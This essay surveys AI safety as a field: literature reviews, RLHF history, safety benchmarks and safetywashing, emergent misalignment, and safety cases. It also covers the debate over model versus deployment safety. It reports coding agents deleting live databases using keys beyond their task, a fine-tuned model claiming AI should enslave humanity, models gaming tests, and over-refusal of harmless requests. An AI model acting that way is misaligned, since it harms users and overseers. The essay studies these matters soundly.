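The argument from explanation is the stronger of the two. It would be odd to count a method for finding dangerous outputs as safety research when it finds a bomb recipe but not when it finds a racist insult.

The argument about reducing harm comes close to being true by definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that the first community picks the projects that can be expected to prevent the most harm, so it prevents more than a community that excludes some of them. Real funders have to estimate what each project will achieve, and a broad definition doesn't improve their estimates.

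A hypothetical funder can afford one of two projects. The first would make triage assistants better at recognising severe asthma, and the funder expects it to save 50 lives. The second would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a billion people by one in ten million. Its expected benefit is 1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 100 lives, twice that of the first. If the true reduction is one in a hundred million, the expected benefit is 10 lives, and the first project is the better choice. The funder currently has no way to test which figure is right by experiment.

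Other comparisons lack a common unit. A third project might stop a model from repeating demeaning stereotypes about disabled people. There is no agreed way to weigh that against 50 lives, and people who have faced such stereotypes may weigh it differently from people who haven't. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note in a footnote that AI safety researchers assume certain outcomes are harmful and can be measured, and that work challenging those assumptions often falls outside the field. Ranking projects on their merits therefore depends on answers to questions that are mostly outside AI safety as they define it.

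They address the worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophic risk. They reply that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it deserved to, though they suspect it wouldn't.

This reply underestimates a practical problem that their own paper helps to identify. They point out that technical work is much easier to do, and to assess, on systems that already exist. A committee that asks for evidence of results will therefore tend to prefer work on present harms, even if a rare disaster would cause more harm in expectation. If the disaster could be final, the committee would never get the evidence that might have changed its mind. A funder could guard against this by reserving part of its budget for rare, severe risks. That would bring back a limited form of automatic priority without requiring anyone to deny that bias is a safety problem.

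The advice about company teams also needs more support than a definition. Hospitals treat both infections and falls as patient safety problems, yet often have different specialists for each. A company could accept that discrimination is a safety problem and still keep two teams, as long as they share what they find. A merged team might notice connections that two teams would miss, but it might also drop the harms its manager finds least interesting, and no one can predict which from a definition.

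### What 383 safety papers were about

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined AI safety publications to find out what the field covers. They thought that tying AI safety closely to human extinction could exclude researchers who approach safety differently, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the extinction argument against safety measures in general.

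They searched two large databases of academic literature for papers that combined terms for AI or machine learning with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, which closed on 1 November 2023, produced 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. After removing papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, they were left with 383.

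Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by the risk each one addressed, using eight categories. The largest was noise and outliers, which covers systems that fail when their data contain errors or unusual cases. The second largest was a lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its answers. The smallest was undesirable behaviour, which included the papers on malevolent or superintelligent AI. Most of the papers dealt with problems that an engineer would recognise from other technologies, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see AI safety as a natural extension of older safety research.

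Their method made this result likely. A search for "robust" brings in many ordinary machine learning papers about messy data. The method also left out most papers that had not been peer reviewed, along with the forums where Ahmed and colleagues found the community sharing its ideas. The smallest category doesn't contain all the work relevant to catastrophe, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh put research on AI systems whose goals conflict with human preferences under "lack of control enforcement".

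The review is good evidence that many researchers do safety work, in the broad sense, without worrying about extinction. It is much weaker evidence about the people who call themselves AI safety researchers. It also missed some of the work most important to the shared-duty view, because its rule against narrow applications would have excluded a study useful only for hospital triage.

### Who writes papers with whom

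Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authors to test whether safety and ethics researchers work together, as the large overlap between their subjects might suggest. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025: four on machine learning, five on language technology and three on ethics or on secure and trustworthy AI.

The researchers kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a trial on 225 papers, the keywords caught most of the relevant papers but also many irrelevant ones, so the researchers used a language model to judge whether each paper was about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers.

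Each paper then received a score equal to the number of safety keywords it matched divided by the total number of safety and ethics keywords it matched. A paper on attacking a triage assistant to find its weaknesses might match "red teaming" on the safety list and "AI in healthcare" on the ethics list, for a score of 0.5. Papers that scored 1 were classed as pure safety (2,874 papers), those that scored 0 as pure ethics (2,959), and all those in between as mixed (609). Authors received scores from their papers in the same way, and the map included the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

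Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either the safety camp or the ethics camp. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. These figures would be consistent with about 47 of every 100 collaborations joining two safety authors, 36 joining two ethics authors and 17 joining one of each. If authors in camps of these sizes had chosen partners at random, about half of the collaborations would have stayed within one camp.

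The method probably makes the gap look larger than it is. The calculation leaves no room for mixed authors, who make up 51% of the people on the map, so it must either omit them or assign each to a side. Co-authors also get their labels partly from the papers they wrote together, so two people whose only papers are two they wrote together will always receive the same label.

Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence on a few people would exist however they divided the network.

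Another of their results supports a more modest conclusion. Within five co-authorship links, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling, which suggests a real barrier between the camps. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers could reach each other within five links, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. Co-authorship also shows only who works together, and people in each camp may still read the other's papers.

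### Problems that fall between the fields

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh studied the divide again with a larger collection, comparing 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, many from the websites of AI companies and research institutes. Both fields worked on the problems of unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and models whose reasoning nobody can follow. The safety papers became more like the ethics papers over time, though Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh caution that this may be because AI writing tools are making all papers sound alike.

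Safety and ethics researchers often want different things from the same research. Safety researchers mostly try to explain a model's behaviour to prevent failures, while ethics researchers want explanations that help people hold someone accountable after a failure. A patient given the asthma answer would have reason to want both. Ethics researchers also often involve the people a system affects, a practice that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found almost completely absent from safety research.

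Silva and Oduro counted papers using a deliberately narrow definition of AI safety, close to the one in companies' safety frameworks. A language model classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook the number of ethics papers (1,213). Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned AI harming people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Part of that difference comes from the definitions, which placed most research on social bias under ethics and did not count a mention of catastrophic risk as harm to people. Fewer than 1% of safety papers used evidence from deployed systems, compared with about 5% of ethics papers.

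The same count weakens the argument that only a narrow definition of the field can protect work on catastrophic risk. Of the 2,182 safety papers from the six years, 28 were mainly about controlling AI systems, deception by them, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. The true share of relevant work is certainly higher, because Silva and Oduro excluded preprints, workshops and company reports, and some researchers study models' internal workings out of concern about catastrophe. Even so, a field can define itself by catastrophic risk while publishing most of its conference papers on other topics.

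Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's most telling examples concern harm caused by safety measures. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models better behaved, disadvantaged minority users, especially speakers of African American English. All of these papers presented this as an ethics problem, so an engineer who builds such a filter could follow the safety literature closely and never come across the problem. They describe this division of work as "you handle fairness, we handle alignment", with nobody checking how the pieces interact.

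## Whether AI safety has expertise of its own, 2017 to 2026

Researchers who can't agree on what AI safety includes may still know things that other engineers don't. One way to tell is to ask whether ordinary product work would have produced the specialists' results anyway. This is hard to judge for the field's best-known technique, because it also made chatbots commercially successful.

### Learning from human feedback

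Many tasks are easier to judge than to describe. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg, where an engineer's formula for a good result would probably leave something out. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, connected this problem with Bostrom's and Russell's warnings about machines that pursue the wrong objective. They proposed letting people choose between examples of a system's behavior instead of writing a formula.

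1. The system attempts the task, and a program selects pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches both clips and picks the better one.
3. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score.
4. The system practises to raise its score, while new clips go to the person for comparison.

If the reward model gives two clips total scores of r₁ and r₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of about 73%. If the person picks the second clip, training moves the two scores closer together. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback.

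OpenAI's alignment team later used the method on GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word on a web page rather than to do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own. The contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On tasks where an answer should use only the text supplied, the trained models invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, but they showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. OpenAI released ChatGPT, also trained with human feedback, in November 2022.

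On one reading of this history, safety was always part of capability. A model that does not do what its user asks is a bad product, so companies had a commercial reason to fix the problem. Safety researchers also did not invent the idea of learning from people's ratings or preferences. Christiano and colleagues cited more than a dozen earlier papers on it and said their algorithm followed the same basic approach as two of them. Their contribution was to make the approach work with large neural networks on much harder tasks.

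The opposite reading is that somebody had to care about the problem before solving it was profitable. About five years passed between the 2017 paper and ChatGPT, and people worried about alignment did much of the work during that time.

Paul Christiano has played down how much depended on the safety researchers who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, he argued that others at OpenAI would have developed the method, and that training on good sample conversations would have made ChatGPT about as successful. Another commenter replied that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own version, except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. The commenter meant this as a criticism, arguing that safety researchers had helped to start a commercial race,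 with an effect comparable to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

The evidence best fits the claim that specialists developed a useful method sooner than others would have, though nobody can know how much sooner, and that demand would probably have produced it eventually. Once a safety method improves a product, ordinary engineers adopt it and it stops looking like safety work. A fairer test of specialist expertise is therefore whether some safety problems remain, or get worse, as products improve.

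### How the safetywashing study worked

Ren, Basart and colleagues ran a version of that test in *Safetywashing* (2024). Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. They suspected that many benchmarks (standard tests) described as measuring safety really measured how capable a model was. If so, a company could train a bigger model, report a higher safety score and claim progress on safety, which they called safetywashing.

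They began by giving each model a single capability score. They collected results for 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, such as school mathematics and medical exam questions, and put all 12 on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most, and used that combination as the score. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others, so the combination captured about 71% of the variation. For example, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

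Next they used Spearman's correlation to compare each model's rank on capability with its rank on a safety benchmark. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 on safety. Two models' ranks each differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8, or 80%. A correlation near zero means the two rankings are only weakly related, if at all. A negative correlation means more capable models tend to score lower on safety.

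For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They called correlations below 40% low.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (used in research on scalable oversight) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
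| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving chat answers that match human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating social groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
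| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Ren and colleagues also found a similar pattern when they compared safety scores with the computing power used to train each model, where they could find or estimate it.

Small choices in measurement could change the result greatly. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If one model is right 90% of the time and always says it is 90% sure, and another is right 60% of the time and always says 60%, both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure, adds to the calibration error a second term, which here equals the chance of being right times the chance of being wrong. The first model therefore scores 0.09 and the second 0.24. Lower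 is better, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

### What a high correlation proves

A high correlation is good evidence that a score will probably rise as companies build more capable models, whether or not anyone works on safety. It is a reason to distrust a company that credits its safety programme for the higher score, and it may be a reason for researchers to work on something else.

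A high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is unrelated to safety. If more capable models recognised severe asthma more often, a test of triage advice might have a 90% correlation with capability, and patients would still be safer. The company's only mistake would be to credit its safety team. A high correlation also doesn't show that the problem will disappear. Spearman's correlation uses ranks, so the most capable model could come first on the triage test and still send home one in five patients with severe asthma.

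Low correlations also need careful interpretation, because a badly designed test could produce almost random scores, which would have a correlation near zero with capability. The benchmark's design nearly guarantees the strongly negative result for biological weapons, because it marks models down for knowledge of biology, and more capable models have more of it.

Ren and colleagues went further and called alignment theory, the practice of reasoning from imagined dangers to research problems, a counterproductive guide for machine-learning research, but their figures don't establish that. Their two alignment benchmarks measured which chat answers people, or a model standing in for people, preferred. Bostrom worried about a machine that gives answers people like until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. Ren and colleagues themselves say that such benchmarks miss the rare cases that concern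 alignment researchers, which is a criticism more of the tests than of the theory.

The lower half of the table best supports the specialist view. Among these models, the more capable ones tended to flatter more and were no better at resisting jailbreaks. A team that worked only on capability would have had no reason to expect either problem to go away. Someone had to work on them deliberately, although that person could have been a product engineer rather than a safety specialist.

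### What later studies found

Several later studies also found that more capable models are not safer in every way. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, separated accuracy (whether a model's beliefs are correct) from honesty (whether it says what it believes when pressured to lie). Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality rating and its tendency to avoid dangerous actions.

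Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested models as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. Models that scored higher on tests of knowledge tended to be better at completing customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but they tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak secrets (−0.44 across 21 models). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers extended the comparison to 40 models. Models from different companies also differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar. This is consistent with companies' deliberate choices affecting safety, but the study can't rule out other causes.

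Wang and colleagues also give two reasons for caution about this kind of research. The first is that two safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. The second concerns R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model judges whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

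The largest follow-up suggests that safety researchers don't yet agree on what they are measuring. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of the same capability usually ranked the models in a similar order, but benchmarks of the same safety property, such as bias, often did not, and sometimes their rankings ran in opposite directions. Refusing harmful requests was clearly distinct from capability, but models that refused more of them also tended to refuse harmless ones.

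One of their examples concerns BBQ, a test of social bias. A model might be told that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, yet BBQ is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

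Weak agreement between benchmarks may partly reflect real differences in what they measure. Bias against one group in hiring may be a different problem from bias against another in medical advice, and Desai and colleagues warn against treating every low correlation as a sign of bad construction. But some of the confusion seems avoidable. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of about 210 benchmarks, found that only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. In 68% of the benchmarks reviewed, the model answered isolated questions, whereas a patient would probably ask a triage assistant several in a row.

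These findings count against any claim that AI safety is a mature science. They are also examples of specialist work, because a product team that wants a good score has little reason to ask whether the test is worth using. But much of the method came from outside AI safety. Desai and colleagues adapted a framework that psychologists had published in 1959.

### Emergent misalignment

The best example of a finding that product teams would probably have missed came from a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with security flaws. *Nature* published their article in January 2026. According to a summary by Nature Asia, the journal's regional site, the original model rarely produced insecure code, while the retrained one did so more than 80% of the time.

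The training was meant to produce that result. But the researchers also asked the retrained model questions unrelated to code, and about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. Its philosophical reflections included the claim that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes offered harmful or violent advice on other subjects. The researchers chose the questions, so the 20% figure is not an estimate of how often an ordinary user would get such an answer.

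The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment and found it in several leading models, including one from the Chinese company Alibaba. They suggested that training a model to behave badly at one task reinforces bad behaviour in general. It remains unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to another, according to Nature Asia.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism. They tried different training schedules but found no strong example of one that taught the narrow task equally well with less misalignment elsewhere. However, a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The training also shifted that activity in similar directions for the narrow task and the unrelated questions, which may partly explain why the misalignment spreads.

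It took safety expertise to think of asking the questions, but not to recognise that the answers were bad, just as any doctor could see that the asthma advice was wrong. A company that sells a coding tool tests the tool's code and would fix any security flaws it found, but it has no obvious reason to ask the tool about humanity's future. Researchers had a reason to ask if they already suspected that training can change a model in unintended ways.

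Ordinary developers can also act on the result. A company that adapts a general model for hospital triage would be wise to test it on other subjects too, in case the extra training has changed it in unintended ways. No one has shown that training on medical records would have the effect that training on insecure code did. But the test takes little effort, and any engineer can run it once a specialist has explained why it matters.

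### Arguing that a system is safe

Specialists are also adapting methods from older industries. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why safety cases don't transfer directly to AI.

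Aircraft engineers start from a specification and show that the aircraft meets it. AI developers find out what a model can do after training it, so they have no complete specification to check it against. There may also be no agreed right answer, so a reviewer might have to argue that a triage assistant is no worse than the hospital's existing phone line, which perhaps nobody formally tested. A hospital that builds its assistant on another company's model may not control updates, so the version it approved might not be the one in use a month later.

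Lee and colleagues keep the engineers' basic structure of claims, arguments and evidence, and add templates for these situations. They apply the templates to an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. This work looks more like a new branch of safety engineering than a separate science, and it partly supports the engineers who complained that AI safety had neglected their methods.

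AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. Older engineering has no real equivalent of this problem. A model's ability to recognise a test doesn't prove Bostrom right about its motives, but it makes passing one weaker evidence than it used to be. This is the strongest current argument that AI safety needs knowledge of its own.

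### A small field without licences

Few people have this knowledge. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on LessWrong, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related work such as policy. He reached the total of 1,100, up from about 400 in 2022, by listing organisations and estimating the relevant staff at each. This method suits institutes that describe their work as AI safety, but it misses most of the people to whom the shared-duty view applies, such as a hospital engineer who spends half the week testing a triage assistant.

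Silva and Oduro found that only about 3% of the conference papers they classified were about safety, but they defined safety narrowly, and much safety research appears elsewhere.

Safety spending is harder to count, because companies rarely publish it. Britain's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. One fund is a small part of all safety spending, so the two figures show only the size of the industry these researchers are trying to keep up with.

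The field has begun to build the institutions of a profession. The University of York trains doctoral students in the safety of AI-enabled autonomous systems. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Its name covers both AI safety and AI ethics, two communities that seldom write papers together. But working in AI safety doesn't require a particular degree, and joining the association doesn't give anyone a licence.

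Researchers also do not routinely check one another's results, according to a small pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, the code of conduct proposed in July 2026. Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, who wrote the code, examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations properly, and four reported worst-case results or tests against an adversary. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

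With only ten papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Navaie did all the coding himself. He also did not examine papers from other parts of AI, so alignment research may be no worse than those fields. Checking does happen in some cases. Within about two years of the safetywashing study, two unconnected teams returned to its question with newer models and different benchmarks, and found a more complicated answer.

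Navaie's code has eight principles and a scoring system that journals, funders and laboratories could apply to a piece of research. It is meant for judging claims and would not certify a system as safe or bar a careless researcher from the field. In Britain, a tribunal can stop a doctor from practising by striking them off the medical register for serious misconduct or incompetence. An AI safety researcher who hides a dangerous result might lose a job or a reputation, but could start work at another company the next day.

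The British government has considered something closer to a profession for AI assurance, the work of checking AI systems on behalf of others. Its September 2025 *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* set out plans for a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills required, which could lead to professional certification or registration. A hospital could then look for a registered assessor before buying a triage assistant. But as long as registration stayed voluntary, an assessor who lost it could keep working for clients who didn't ask about it.

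A compulsory licence could help safety staff resist pressure from their employers. An engineer who could lose their licence for approving a dangerous design has a strong reason to refuse, and an employer who wants it approved must find another licensed engineer willing to take the same risk. For staff like Boeing's, whose managers could influence their pay, a pay rise would not easily outweigh the risk of losing a licence that the employer doesn't control.

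Examiners would need to know what to test, however. Medical schools can test students on the signs of a failing airway because doctors agree on them. An examiner in AI safety could reasonably ask why a high score on a safety benchmark might be misleading, or why a coding model needs tests unrelated to code. It would be much harder to set a question on which benchmark a hospital should trust, because two tests of the same safety property may rank the same models in opposite orders.

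## Whether safety lies in the model or in its use, 2024 to 2026

Benchmarks usually score a model on its own, outside the hospital or office that will use it. In March 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in the newsletter now called Normal Tech, that safety depends largely on where and how people use a model, so examining models alone can seldom settle whether AI is safe. If they are right, specialists who work only on models can't deliver what companies and governments expect of them, and more of the responsibility falls on whoever puts a model to use.

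### An email with nothing wrong in it

Their first example is phishing. Suppose a criminal asks a model to write an email telling an accountant that a project deadline is today and that the documents are behind a link. The link leads to a fake login page that steals passwords. A real colleague might send the same email. Only the page is malicious, and the model has no access to it, so the model has no basis for refusing.

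If 1,000 people ask for an email like this and 10 of them are criminals, a model that refuses everyone stops all 10 criminals and turns away 990 honest people. A model that refuses half the requests at random stops about five criminals and turns away about 495 honest people. Better training can't improve on this while the requests look alike. An email scanner can do better because it checks where the link goes, and the company running the model might notice that one account has asked for hundreds of urgent messages to strangers.

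Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model. They still want people to test models by attacking them, mainly to warn defenders about what new things criminals can do. They argue that outsiders should lead this work, because a developer that discovers a misuse it can't prevent would have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them. It should also refuse to reproduce copyrighted text it has memorised. The essay originally listed intimate images made without consent as well, until a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person shown has agreed. A developer can only prevent such images by making the model refuse all nude images, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider worthwhile, though they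 wouldn't say the same of refusing to write any emails. The correction makes the argument less absolute than its title. A safeguard in the model can work without any context if people accept losing the legitimate uses it blocks, and they might accept losing a good deal of legitimate biology to prevent a pandemic.

The essay is also mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias, and they exclude people's reliance on flawed medical advice, where they say studying models makes sense. The asthma answer was a failure of that kind, because the model had been given the warning signs. Anyone who cites the essay to show that only the hospital can make a triage assistant safe claims more than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

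They admit that their view leaves responsibility for misuse "extremely messy". If safety were a property of models, a company could be liable whenever its model failed to meet a guarantee. Without such guarantees, they say, nobody has a good account of how to divide liability. They would start by requiring whoever hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, and they point to the principle that whoever can avoid a harm most cheaply should do so. They also think developers morally owe part of what misuse costs everyone else, though the law has no way to collect it. Their view therefore doesn't settle who should pay for a safeguard, even when it identifies the best place for one.

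### Motors, locks and alarms

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it. He wrote that choosing between them takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either kind don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that aligning models is useful, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. O'Keefe's reply implies that choosing well requires people who know enough about both models and their uses, which a typical hospital manager or machine-learning researcher does not.

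Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who also founds and invests in AI companies, went further, arguing that only applications are safe or unsafe. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, from mid-2024, he opposed a California bill that he feared would make developers liable if someone used their models to do enormous damage. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor, and that a law that held motor manufacturers liable for bombs would also deprive people of blenders.

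The argument is persuasive about bombs, but a motor can also overheat and start a fire in an ordinary blender, and buyers expect the manufacturer to have tested for that. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* similarly points out that developers of food, medicines and buildings often have to test their products before release. Ng himself conceded something similar in *The difference between AI safety and responsible AI*. He mocked the idea of "laptop safety" but wrote that an aeroplane is unsafe if it is likely to have a mishap even with a skilled and attentive pilot.

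Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also worked at OpenAI, compared AI safety to computer security in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He argued that no single discovery will make AI safe, just as none made computers secure. Security engineers rely on several imperfect layers of protection, which take years to install. Researchers knew by 1996 that MD5, a method for making digital fingerprints of files, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems still used it in 2020.

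Barak thinks developers put too much effort into refusals and too little into detection. He quotes a former colleague who said that houses are protected from burglary by their alarms, not their locks. Suppose a model refuses 95% of someone's requests for dangerous help. If each attempt is independent, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95^50). If the model instead answers everything but a monitor flags 5% of dangerous queries, the same 50 queries have a 92% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Real attempts aren't independent, and somebody has to investigate the alarms, including the false ones. Even so, a fairly weak detector can be worth having against a persistent attacker.

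### When the AI system does the acting

All these arguments become harder to apply to agents, which carry out tasks themselves. The phishing example depends on the model seeing only one part of the scheme. An agent that ran the whole campaign would write the email and build the fake login page, so it could recognise the fraud. A careful criminal could get round this by giving the two jobs to separate agents.

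Agents can also do damage when nobody intends any. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS in nine seconds on 24 April 2026. Car-rental firms use PocketOS's software to manage bookings. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that it had been working in a separate test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It used a digital key meant for a narrow purpose, but the key gave broad access to PocketOS's account with Railway, a cloud platform. One command deleted the data and the backups stored with them. When some customers arrived to collect cars, the rental firms couldn't find their bookings.

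Most of this account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, who had reason to spread the blame. Reports also emphasized a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. Language models can produce a plausible explanation for almost any mistake, so the confession is poor evidence of why the deletion happened.

In July 2025 another agent, on the coding platform Replit, deleted a customer's live database despite an instruction to change nothing. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to the production server deleted a finished season. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker, though Cyera sells protection against such failures.

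These incidents partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. In a test environment, a command to delete stored data is as routine as an email about a deadline, and whether it does serious harm depends on what the agent can reach. But using a key that nobody had supplied for the task, and not checking what the command would delete, would be reckless almost anywhere. This supports O'Keefe's point, because a model that reliably stopped to ask would be safer for every customer.

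Ng's comparison with a motor is weakest here, because a motor doesn't act to keep itself running when someone unplugs it. His test for aeroplanes is more useful. By that test, if an agent often destroys data even when careful, competent customers use it, the fault lies in how the developer built it. Emergent misalignment, in which training GPT-4o on insecure code made it misbehave on unrelated subjects, is also hard to describe as a fault in anyone's application.

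Barak expected AI agents to deal with several parties whose aims conflict and to take in material from many sources, some of it planted by attackers. He wanted AI systems that keep to a detailed specification even under those conditions, and said that nobody yet knew how to build them. His preference for alarms over locks fits agents less well, because prevention matters more than detection when an action can't be undone. An alarm would have alerted PocketOS within seconds, but only after its data was gone.

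Prevention doesn't have to depend on the model's judgement. Crane, quoted in the *Indian Express* article "No warning, no confirmation", said the written instructions companies give a model are "advisory, not enforcing". *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) draws the same conclusion about coding agents and recommends fixed limits on what they can do. An agent fixing a failed software test would get permission for that job alone, with a short-lived key for each operation. Researchers have not yet tested how well such limits work in real software projects, where documents often contain genuine commands that look much like an attacker's.

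### The factory-gate essay

Somebody in each organisation would have to set those limits. In 2026 the cybersecurity practitioner who warned of the "factory-gate fallacy" argued in *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed* that every organisation that uses AI, or works among others that do, needs named people responsible for its safety and security. A hospital's specialist would review the triage assistant, check whether some groups of patients get worse advice, and decide when a person must step in.

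Part of the reasoning comes from Jens Rasmussen, a safety researcher who argued in 1997 that organisations under pressure to save money and effort drift towards unsafe practices, usually without anyone deciding to. A hospital might at first have a nurse read every answer its AI assistant gives, then one in ten, then only the ones patients complain about. A safety specialist in the hospital could notice this drift, which the developer can't see.

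The essay ties the staffing to the number of people a system reaches. Below 1,000 people a week, one part-time owner with the authority to stop the system would be enough. Above that, the organisation would need full-time staff, and above a million a week, or for critical infrastructure, separate people to run the system, validate it and audit the work. This is practical, but the number of people reached is the wrong measure for a small hospital. A triage assistant with 800 patients a week could get a part-time owner while a shop's chatbot with 5,000 customers got full-time staff.

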